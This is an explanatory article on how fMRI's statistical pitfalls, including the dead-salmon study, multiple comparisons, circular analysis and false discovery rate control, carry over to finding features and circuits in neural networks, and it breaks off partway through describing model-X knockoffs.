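# Circular analysis and false positives: what brain imaging's statistical errors mean for finding features in neural networks

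## How brain imaging and network analysis turn many measurements into a few findings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is a common way to study the living human brain at work. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks. Both produce far more measurements than anyone could report. A brain scan records a signal from each of tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue, and a language model produces thousands of internal numbers for every word. Researchers in both fields search these measurements for the few that respond to something of interest, such as grammar or emotion, and report those. But among enough noisy measurements a few will always look remarkable, so researchers also need to know whether the ones they report would have stood out by chance.

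Around 2009, brain-imaging researchers showed that their analyses could produce false or exaggerated findings. Standard methods found activity in a dead salmon, and circular analysis (selecting data that show an effect, then measuring the effect in the same data) gave implausibly high correlations. Researchers who look inside neural networks now search for features in much the same way, so they are open to the same errors.

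### From a brain scan to a region of interest

An fMRI scanner measures the firing of neurons only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more energy and more blood flows to them, which raises the local share of oxygen-rich blood and strengthens the magnetic signal there. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is slow. It typically peaks five or six seconds after a stimulus and needs about twelve to return to baseline (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*).

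The scanner measures this signal separately in each voxel, a cube of tissue with a volume of 1 to 125 cubic millimetres. It takes a new image every two or three seconds. Each image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009).

Researchers learn little from brain activity during a single task, because almost any task engages most of the brain. Seeing the stimulus uses visual cortex, for example, and pressing a button uses motor cortex. So researchers alternate two tasks and look at the contrast, the difference in signal between them. A regression for each voxel estimates that difference, and dividing the estimate by its uncertainty gives a t-value. Software then makes a statistical map by colouring the t-values onto a picture of the brain.

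To turn a map of 100,000 numbers into a finding, the researcher has to summarize it or relate it to something else, and both require picking a set of voxels, called the region of interest. The researcher can choose the voxels by anatomy (for example, everything in the amygdala), by how the voxels responded, or by both.

Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, combined areas defined in advance with voxels selected from each person's own data. Their 24 participants read twelve-word sentences and lists of twelve pronounceable nonwords. The team started from five broad areas of the left hemisphere where earlier participants had shown a language response. Within each area, they kept the 10% of each person's voxels with the highest t-values for sentences over nonwords. Researchers call a contrast used this way a localizer,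 and they run further tests to learn what else the selected voxels respond to. Here, a demanding spatial memory task produced no rise in signal in the language regions.

Each participant did every version of the reading task twice. The team chose voxels using data from one run and measured their response to sentences and nonwords in the other, then swapped the runs and averaged the results.

### What researchers pick out in a neural network

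Neural networks are much easier to measure than brains because researchers can inspect every internal number. What researchers look for has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on single neurons, some of which tracked quotation marks or brackets, followed by a wave of work with probes between 2016 and 2019. It reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

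Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes its input from this list, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it.

A **unit** is a single number inside the network, such as the activation of one neuron or one coordinate of the residual stream. The simplest way to score a unit is by the difference in its activation between two conditions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) explicitly bases its method on fMRI localizers. The procedure records every unit's activation at the last token of grammatical sentences and of matching ungrammatical ones, takes absolute values, computes a t-value for the difference between the two sets, and keeps the top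 1% of units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses a similar procedure but averages each unit's activation over all the tokens of a prompt.

An **attention head** is a component that moves information between token positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens before it. A researcher can score a head by the pattern of these weights, for example by how much weight falls on the token just before the current one.

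Neither score shows that the network uses the component. To test that, researchers use **ablation**. They replace the component's contribution with zero, its average or its value on another input, and measure how much the output changes. Researchers can also score a whole layer by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the layer's activations. The score is the probe's accuracy. High accuracy means that the layer contains information about the property, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

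Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller model meant to get around this by rewriting the network's activations in terms of a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector h, it computes a list of non-negative coefficients z = σ(Wh + b), nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + c. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. An **SAE feature** is a column of D, which is a direction in activation space, together with its coefficient on each input. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

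A **circuit** is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a given task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), and an edge connects two components when one takes in what the other has written to the residual stream. To score an edge, a researcher runs the network on a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and a corrupted one, "The books on the table", then swaps the edge's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. Methods that need less compute estimate this change from gradients. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

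The usual test of a circuit is its **faithfulness**, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines faithfulness as the change in a metric M between the corrupted and clean prompts with only the circuit intact, divided by the same change in the full network, so a perfect match gives 1. For example, M could be the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural verb. Suppose that in the full network M rises from −0.6 on the corrupted prompt to +0.6 on the clean one, a change of 1.2. If M rises only to +0.48 when every edge outside the circuit is fixed at its corrupted value, the change is 1.08 and the faithfulness is 1.08 / 1.2 = 0.9.

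### Telling a finding from luck

Suppose a researcher wants to find a unit that responds to questions. She writes 20 pairs of prompts, each a question and a statement with the same content, and finds a unit that is more active on the question in 15 pairs.

The **null hypothesis** is that the effect is absent. Here, that means the unit responds no differently to questions, so each pair amounts to a coin toss. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.021, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so many researchers would call the result significant. If the null hypothesis is true, that result is a **false positive**.

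The p-value is the probability that an indifferent unit would reach at least 15 out of 20 by chance, not the probability that the unit is indifferent. If she had searched 1,000 indifferent units, about 21 would have reached that score.

**Effect size**, unlike the p-value, measures how big the difference is, here 75% of pairs against the 50% expected by chance. A unit that responds more strongly to the question in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs has a far smaller p-value, about 0.00003, but an effect (52%) that hardly anyone would care about.

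**Held-out data** are data that were not used to choose what to test. If the researcher writes 20 new pairs, a unit with no real preference will respond more strongly to the question in about 10 of them, whatever its score on the first 20. A unit that does so 75% of the time will average 15. This is why Tuckute and colleagues used one run to choose voxels and the other to measure them.

### What varies when the network does not

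Coin tosses are a natural analogy for brain signals, which differ from one trial to the next. Chance also affects findings about a trained network, even though the network is deterministic and gives the same activations for the same prompt every time, apart from rounding differences between machines. This is because the researcher has looked at a sample and wants to draw conclusions about questions in general, or about language models in general.

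The prompts are the most obvious part of the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of edges in the language model GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. They also built 100 new prompt sets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original set) and used each set to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. This score averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges.

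Whether this matters depends on what the researcher claims. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using tokens from different frequency bands, from common to rare. The circuits had different edges, but edges found in only one band mostly helped on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So a researcher can find different edges in each analysis even when the circuits perform the same function.

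Templates are a second source of variation. Researchers usually create prompts by filling in the blanks of a few sentence patterns rather than collecting them from existing text. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found a smaller effect when they paraphrased prompts, with an average overlap of 0.799, higher than under the bootstrap. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they averaged scores over a whole prompt set before choosing edges, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

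Findings can also depend on the network's random seed, which sets its weights before training. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of the same small transformers from different seeds and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed heads that attend to the previous token and found that, across seeds, they formed at similar points in training but in different places in the network. The finding that such a head appears early in training could therefore hold for many networks, even though its exact location, such as head 3 in layer 5, may be specific to one.

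The features an SAE finds can also depend on its random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed, and counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting the unstable features damaged the reconstruction far less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the overlap between seeds falls as the number of features in the dictionary grows.

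### Two questions to keep apart

A researcher who has a finding from a trained network can use held-out data and resampling to test whether it would recur on new prompts. To test whether the method would also report the finding in an untrained network, the researcher keeps the architecture, randomizes the weights and repeats the whole analysis.

A finding can hold up on new data without depending much on what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative from the layers of BERT, an early transformer. On sentences the probes had not trained on, accuracy was well above chance at every layer. The paper then repeats the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The p-value is (1 + k) / (100 + 1), where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network.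 By this test, no layer of the trained network stood out from the random copies, though scores tended to rise in the later layers. The probes' accuracy was real and would presumably hold up on further reviews, but it needed little that BERT had learned. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own vector, and a probe can work out which words go with praise.

Conversely, a circuit may perform far better than anything found in a random network and still lose a quarter of its edges when someone draws new prompts.

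Brain researchers have no untrained brain to scan, and a dead salmon is about as close as they have come. Otherwise the two procedures line up step by step:

| Step | Functional MRI | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | BOLD signal in each voxel | Activation of each unit, head or SAE feature |
| Compare | Sentences and nonword lists | Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences; clean and corrupted prompts |
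| Score | t-value per voxel | Activation difference, probe accuracy or ablation effect |
| Select | Top 10% of voxels: a region of interest | Top 1% of units; highest-scoring edges: a circuit |
| Test the selection | Response on a held-out run | Ablation effect or faithfulness on held-out prompts |
| What varies on repetition | People, scanning runs, noise in the signal | Prompts, templates, seeds of the network and the tool |
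| Case with nothing to find | A dead salmon | The same network with random weights |

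## The dead salmon and the error of testing many places at once

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead, mature Atlantic salmon, about 18 inches long and 3.8 pounds in weight. They showed it photographs of people in inclusive and exclusive social situations and asked it to decide what emotion the person in each photo was feeling, a task they later gave to human volunteers. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, a scientist read the standard instructions aloud.

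The photos came in 12 blocks of four, with 2.5 seconds for each photo and 12 seconds of rest between blocks. The scanner took 140 images in 5.8 minutes. The team then ran an ordinary analysis. They smoothed the images, which blends each voxel's signal with its neighbours', and computed a t-value at every voxel to compare photos with rest. They counted a voxel as active if its t-value exceeded 3.15 (p < 0.001) and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. Researchers often add a cluster requirement because real activity tends to spread over neighbouring voxels.

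One cluster, with a volume of 81 cubic millimetres, turned up inside the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller one in its spinal column. An earlier poster by Bennett and colleagues, from 2009, has the counts: of 8,064 voxels searched, 16 were significant. (The figure of 130,000 voxels that often accompanies the story is the size of a typical human scan. The poster also describes the task a little differently, with 15 photos shown for ten seconds each.)

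The team repeated the contrast with two standard corrections for the number of tests, one limiting the family-wise error rate and the other the false discovery rate, both to 0.05. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the team relaxed both limits to 0.25.

The salmon study demonstrates the error of not correcting for multiple comparisons, and correcting fixes it. The team only looked for active voxels. Going back to measure how strongly those 16 voxels responded would have been circular analysis, a separate error that a stricter threshold does not fix. The team makes this distinction in the paper. A study of one fish also can't show how many published findings are false.

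### How false positives add up

Suppose a researcher runs m tests in which the null hypothesis is true, and calls a result significant when p is below α. Each test has a probability α of giving a false positive, so the expected number of false positives is m × α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

The chance of at least one false positive does depend on independence. If the tests are independent, each avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all of them do so with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one is therefore

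1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 40% for ten independent tests and 99.4% for a hundred. A threshold of 0.001 still produces 130 false positives on average over 130,000 voxels, and the chance of getting none is about 3 in 10^57. Searching only the roughly 60,000 voxels that cover the human brain would still produce about 60.

Testing the salmon's 8,064 voxels at a threshold of 0.001 should produce about 8 false positives on average, and the team found 16. If the voxels were independent, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time. But noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, and smoothing increases the correlation, so false positives tend to cluster. One scan might have none and the next two dozen, with the average unchanged. The team also did not account for the similarity between successive images, which can make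 p-values too small. Together, these two effects probably explain the excess.

The grouping also weakens the protection from requiring a minimum cluster size, since smoothed noise forms clusters too. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation by Vul and colleagues in which a threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels found clusters in pure noise almost every time. No single minimum size suits every study. *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* (Bennett, Wolford and Miller, 2009) compares two teams that used the same software to calculate the minimum cluster size that would keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. One team needed 10 voxels and the other needed 81.

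### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05 over m tests, the researcher reports only results with p ≤ 0.05/m. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and m chances of 0.05/m add up to 0.05. With 130,000 voxels, the threshold is about 0.0000004.

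In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that many researchers don't need protection against even a single error. Someone who screens chemicals for possible drugs can accept a few false leads as long as most are good. If R is the number of findings reported and V is the number that are false, the family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero.

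Their procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of i × q/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values, with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within limit? | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
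|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | – | Report |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | – | Report |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | – | Report |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | – | – |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No | – | – |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.040 | No | – | – |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.045 | No | – | – |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No | – | – |

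Without correction, six results pass the 0.05 threshold, and Bonferroni keeps two of them. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five, because rank 5 is the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. Rank 3 is kept too, even though its p-value is above the limit for that rank.

The limits are based on an estimate of the share of false positives among the results that pass. Even if all ten null hypotheses were true, a cutoff of 0.024 would let through only 0.24 false positives on average. Five results pass that cutoff, so a cautious estimate of the false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 would admit a sixth result but increase the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%. The procedure uses the most lenient cutoff that keeps the estimate within q, so it becomes more lenient when there are more real effects.

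When there are no real effects, every finding is false, so V/R is 1 whenever the researcher reports anything. The false discovery rate therefore equals the family-wise error rate. The dead salmon had no real brain activity to detect, so in that study both corrections limited the same error rate.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied both methods to a trial that compared two drug treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The investigators had reported lower mortality with one treatment, based on a p-value of 0.0095. But this was one of 15 comparisons of what happened to the patients after treatment began. With Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, three results were significant, and mortality was not among them. The new procedure added it as a fourth.

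### When the tests are correlated

Bonferroni's method holds however the tests are correlated, because adding up the chances does not require independence. With correlated tests, though, it is stricter than it needs to be. In the extreme case, ten voxels that always carried the same signal would amount to a single test, and Bonferroni would hold the family-wise error rate at 0.5% when the researcher had asked for 5%. Brain researchers therefore often use methods that take the correlation into account. Some estimate how smooth the map is, and others shuffle the data many times to see how extreme the results get by chance. (The smoothness methods rest on assumptions that fail in some common uses.)

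The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers only independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a low p-value in one place makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. If the m tests can depend on each other in any way, the false discovery rate can exceed q by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 12 for 130,000 tests. Dividing q by that factor restores the guarantee, but the researcher misses many more real effects.

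The cases known to reach the worst factor look nothing like ordinary data. But the false discovery rate can also exceed q when the data are normally distributed and correlated. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, proved this for two-sided tests, which many statisticians had believed were safe for about twenty years. The proof is a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes, in which q is 1% and the true rate is above 1.04%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that the rate can exceed q by more. With q at 5%, the worst case is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests.

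Those are lower limits on the worst case, which nobody has yet worked out in general. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves that if correlations fade with distance along the list of tests, the false discovery rate has a ceiling that does not rise with the number of tests. At the size of a brain scan, however, the ceilings the paper calculates for q = 5% are no lower than the one from 2001. The known failures are small, so they probably matter little to brain researchers.

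A bigger practical problem is that the false discovery rate is an average. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated thousands of data sets with no real effects and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. More than 95% of the data sets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. But when the simulated measurements were as correlated as real biological ones, some of the remaining data sets gave false findings for up to a fifth of the measurements tested. In real metabolite data with shuffled group labels, the figure sometimes reached about 85%.

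When tests are correlated, a single chance fluctuation can produce hundreds of false findings together, so even a long list of results may be entirely false. It is usually fair to assume that they can't all be false if the tests are independent. Kanduri and colleagues worked with biological data rather than brain scans, but a smoothed brain map has the same kind of correlation between neighbours.

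### What correction costs

Stricter statistical thresholds miss more real effects. Bennett, Wolford and Miller illustrated this with a simulated image of 100 by 100 pixels, with a real signal in a central square of 50 by 50 and random noise everywhere. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 detected 80% of the signal pixels, Bonferroni correction detected 16%, and controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05 detected 54%. With false discovery rate control, 4.9% of the reported pixels were false positives.

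Without correction, the 7,500 pixels without signal would give about 375 false positives, alongside 2,000 correct detections, so about 16% of the findings would be false. That share is low because a quarter of the image contains signal. If only 100 pixels did, the same threshold would find 80 of them along with 495 false positives, and 86% of the findings would be false. A researcher who uses an uncorrected threshold is relying on real effects being common, usually without knowing whether they are.

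Real scans show a similar difference between the two corrections. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* (2022) found that methods that limit the false discovery rate detected substantially more true effects than those that limit the family-wise error rate. It also criticized researchers for paying little attention to the effects they miss.

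In 2009 the psychologists Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham defended uncorrected thresholds. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) describes their argument that strict correction removes small effects and leaves only the strongest, so the literature gives a distorted picture of the brain. They also thought that false positives should fade as other laboratories fail to repeat them and meta-analyses pool the results, but that a meta-analysis can't include an effect that was never published. They recommended p < 0.005 with a minimum cluster of 10 or 20 voxels. In their simulations, this threshold with the ten-voxel minimum was about as strict as a false discovery rate of 0.05.

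Bennett, Wolford and Miller took the opposite view in the same journal. They thought false positives were harder to undo, because journals seldom publish failures to replicate. As a graduate student, Miller had scanned people to compare true and false memories and found small clusters in the frontal and parietal cortex. None survived correction, and he never published the study. Another group, also using an uncorrected threshold, found different small regions and published them in a major journal. Later studies of the same question reported other patterns, nearly all uncorrected and hard to replicate.

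They also pointed out that correction need not be strict. A researcher who worries about missing real effects can set the false discovery rate at 0.10 or higher and say so. They would even accept an uncorrected map, as long as the researcher also reported the false positive rate it implied across the whole brain.

This seems the stronger position. Lieberman and Cunningham were right that correction hides small effects, but their remedy relies on failed replications being published, and often they weren't. Researchers can also save small effects for later meta-analyses by sharing the whole map without a threshold, as *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (2008) had already encouraged. Their claim that their threshold matched a false discovery rate of 0.05 did not hold up well. Yeung cites a later study in which a stricter rule, p < 0.001 with ten voxels, had a family-wise error rate of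 60% to 90% in most common software.

### How practice changed

By the time of the salmon scan, every major fMRI package offered some form of correction, and most researchers used it. Bennett and colleagues checked 490 fMRI articles published in five journals in 2008 and found that 347 (71%) used correction. The share varied by journal from 60% to 75%. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 posters used it. Some researchers corrected certain contrasts but not others, depending on how the results came out. This is worse than not correcting at all because readers can't tell when it has happened.

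Later surveys found fewer uncorrected studies. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, compares four of them:

| Survey | Studies | Published | No formal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carp (2012) | 241 | 2007–2012 | 41% |
| Guo and colleagues (2014) | 100 | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues (2014) | 814 | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| Yeung (2018) | 388 | 2017 | 4.4% |

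The first three surveys cover overlapping years, so much of the difference between 41% and 6% must come from which journals each one sampled. The second and third drew on leading journals. Carp's survey and Yeung's are easier to compare, because Yeung modelled his search on the earlier ones and covered 125 journals. A large fall between these two is plausible, though its exact size is uncertain. It is also hard to say how much of the fall the salmon study caused, because journals were issuing their own statistical guidelines by 2016.

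Progress was uneven across topics. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of imaging studies of how language recovers after a stroke, found that most analyses of individual voxels lacked appropriate correction and that arbitrary minimum cluster sizes were a major limitation.

Researchers also continued to cite Lieberman and Cunningham to justify uncorrected thresholds. For his 2024 analysis, Yeung read 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited the paper. Of these, 152 cited it to justify a statistical threshold, but only 30 of the 152 (19.7%) used one of the two thresholds it recommended. Another 44 used a corrected threshold, for which the citation was hardly necessary. The remaining 78 used some other combination of uncorrected p-value and cluster size. Many of these were stricter than the recommendation, such as p < 0.001 with 50 voxels, but 51 of the 78 papers gave no reason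 for the change.

Lieberman and Cunningham derived their thresholds from simulated scans with a particular voxel size and amount of smoothing, both of which affect how often noise forms a cluster. None of the 108 papers that used an uncorrected threshold combined the recommended threshold with the same voxel size and smoothing.

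## Searching thousands of network features for a match

An SAE dictionary often has more features than the dead salmon's scan had voxels, and researchers search it in much the same way. Suppose a researcher wants to find the feature that represents sarcasm. She collects 50 sarcastic prompts and 50 sincere ones, runs the network on all of them, and records each feature's highest activation on each prompt. She scores every feature, either by how much its mean activation differs between the two groups or by how accurately it sorts the prompts on its own. She takes the feature with the highest score, reads a few of the texts that activate it most, and calls it the sarcasm feature.

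Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test claims that some SAE features represent reasoning. They compared each feature's mean activation on step-by-step answers to problems with its mean activation on ordinary web text. They scored each feature by Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Their main dictionaries had 16,384 features each, and they kept the 100 with the highest scores.

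### What chance alone would find

If none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary is related to sarcasm, about 819 will still pass a threshold of 0.05 (16,384 × 0.05), and about 16 will pass a threshold of 0.001. Bonferroni's correction would set the threshold at about 0.000003.

The highest-scoring feature will also appear to have a large effect, even if only by chance. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 16,384 will typically be about four standard errors above zero. With 50 prompts in each group, that is a Cohen's d of about 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. Accuracy can mislead in the same way, because if every feature sorted the 100 prompts by coin toss, the best one would still get about 70 right.

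Unlike the features in this simple picture, some real SAE features tend to fire together, so false positives come in groups, as they do in a smoothed brain map. Most real features also fire rarely. A feature that fires on only five of the 100 prompts, all of them sarcastic, can't pass 0.05 in an exact test, because five prompts drawn at random would all come from the same group 5.6% of the time. To pass 0.001, a feature would have to fire on at least 11 prompts, all in one group. An exact test would therefore give fewer than 819 false positives. A t-test can give too low a p-value, because it assumes roughly normal data and these are nearly all zeros. If the feature that fires on five prompts fired equally strongly on each, its p-value in a t-test would be about 0.02.

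A correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg limits chance findings, and collecting more prompts shrinks the effects that chance produces. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, enough that the best of 16,384 irrelevant features would reach a d of only about 0.18. Their top 100 features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and corpus, so they would have remained significant after any reasonable correction.

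These features did respond differently to the two kinds of text. But step-by-step answers differ from web text in vocabulary and style as well as reasoning, and a corrected p-value can't show which of these differences a feature responds to. To find out, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the configuration.

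That range includes some weak effects, since the lowest category required only d ≥ 0.2 and p < 0.05. The team also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result, which makes false positives more likely. But in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect (d ≥ 0.8 and p < 0.01), which is hard to attribute to chance.

The team then examined 248 features that the inserted tokens had not activated. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should not activate it. After up to ten rounds, it judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". The test is strict, since a feature that tracked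 reasoning but also responded to certain phrases would fail. Nobody knows how often a true reasoning feature would pass, because there is no agreed example to test. The paper acknowledges that the results do not rule out that the models represent reasoning across many features at once.

### Names that fit the examples they came from

Naming the feature, the last step of the search, introduces another error. A feature may be active on thousands of tokens, but people usually read only the ten or twenty examples with the highest activation. If it is active on 10,000 tokens, a name that fits the top 20 could be wrong for the other 9,980. Testing the name on more top examples doesn't help much, because the name came from examples of the same kind.

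*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed this problem in single neurons before SAEs were in use. The researchers ran BERT on four text collections and selected the sentences that activated each neuron most in each collection. Annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Neuron 221 appeared to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. The paper concludes that a neuron can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

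The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, which are directions in BERT's activation space. An SAE feature is also a direction, so switching from neurons to features doesn't by itself remove the problem.

The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space and the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. Roughly, similar sentences sit close together in the space, so the top examples for a direction all come from the group that lies farthest along it. In a different collection, another group lies farthest along, and the direction seems to mean something else.

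Some researchers still name and score features from the same top examples. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives the top-activating contexts of each sampled feature and returns both a description and an interpretability score. The paper compares GPT-4o's annotations with those of human annotators, which tests whether GPT-4o is a reliable judge but not whether the contexts are typical of the feature.

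Most automated scoring now separates explaining a feature from testing the explanation. One language model writes the explanation, and a second uses it to make predictions about other texts. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes two common tests. In detection, the scorer predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts which individual tokens do. The explainer in *Group-SAE* is given 20 passages per feature, ten that activate it and ten chosen at random.

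Researchers have also moved away from using only the top examples. *DECODE* (2026) divides each feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the top tenth of a feature's activations was the easiest to tell apart from text that did not activate it, so a score based only on the top examples makes the feature look more interpretable than it is.

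*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests explanations on new texts instead of the original corpus. A language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers run all ten through the network. This comes closest to the change of dataset that exposed the BERT neurons. But the test is easy to pass. An explanation counts as faithful if the first five texts have a higher mean activation than the other five, which could happen up to half the time with an explanation unrelated to the feature.

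Even with better sampling, the scorer may not need the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The activating examples were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so the ninth token was always marked, which almost never happened in the other examples. A rule that only checked the ninth token beat the language models that had produced the stored scores. With this cue removed, shuffled explanations scored close to zero, so researchers can repair the test.

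The choice of comparison texts also matters. Suppose a feature fires only on contract clauses, and the explanation is "legal text". Random passages are rarely legal, so the scorer will do well even though the explanation is far too broad. Testing whether an explanation is too broad requires near misses, such as court rulings in this example. Ma and colleagues had Gemini write near misses.

Scores for the same explanation can also differ widely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature whose explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, in which the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. Over 800 explanations, the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.46. A researcher who tries several scores and reports the best one is again testing many things at once.

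### Comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both start from p-values, which are hard to calculate for features that are mostly zero and overlap with one another. A statistical method called model-X knockoffs works without p-values. It gives each feature a synthetic copy that relates to the other features in the same way but has no connection of its own to the label. A feature that matters should predict the label better than its copy.

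Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 film-review sentences that came with a positive or negative label. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many for the method to handle with that many sentences, so Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take as the null hypothesis for each feature that, once the activations of all the other features are known, this one gives no further information about the label.
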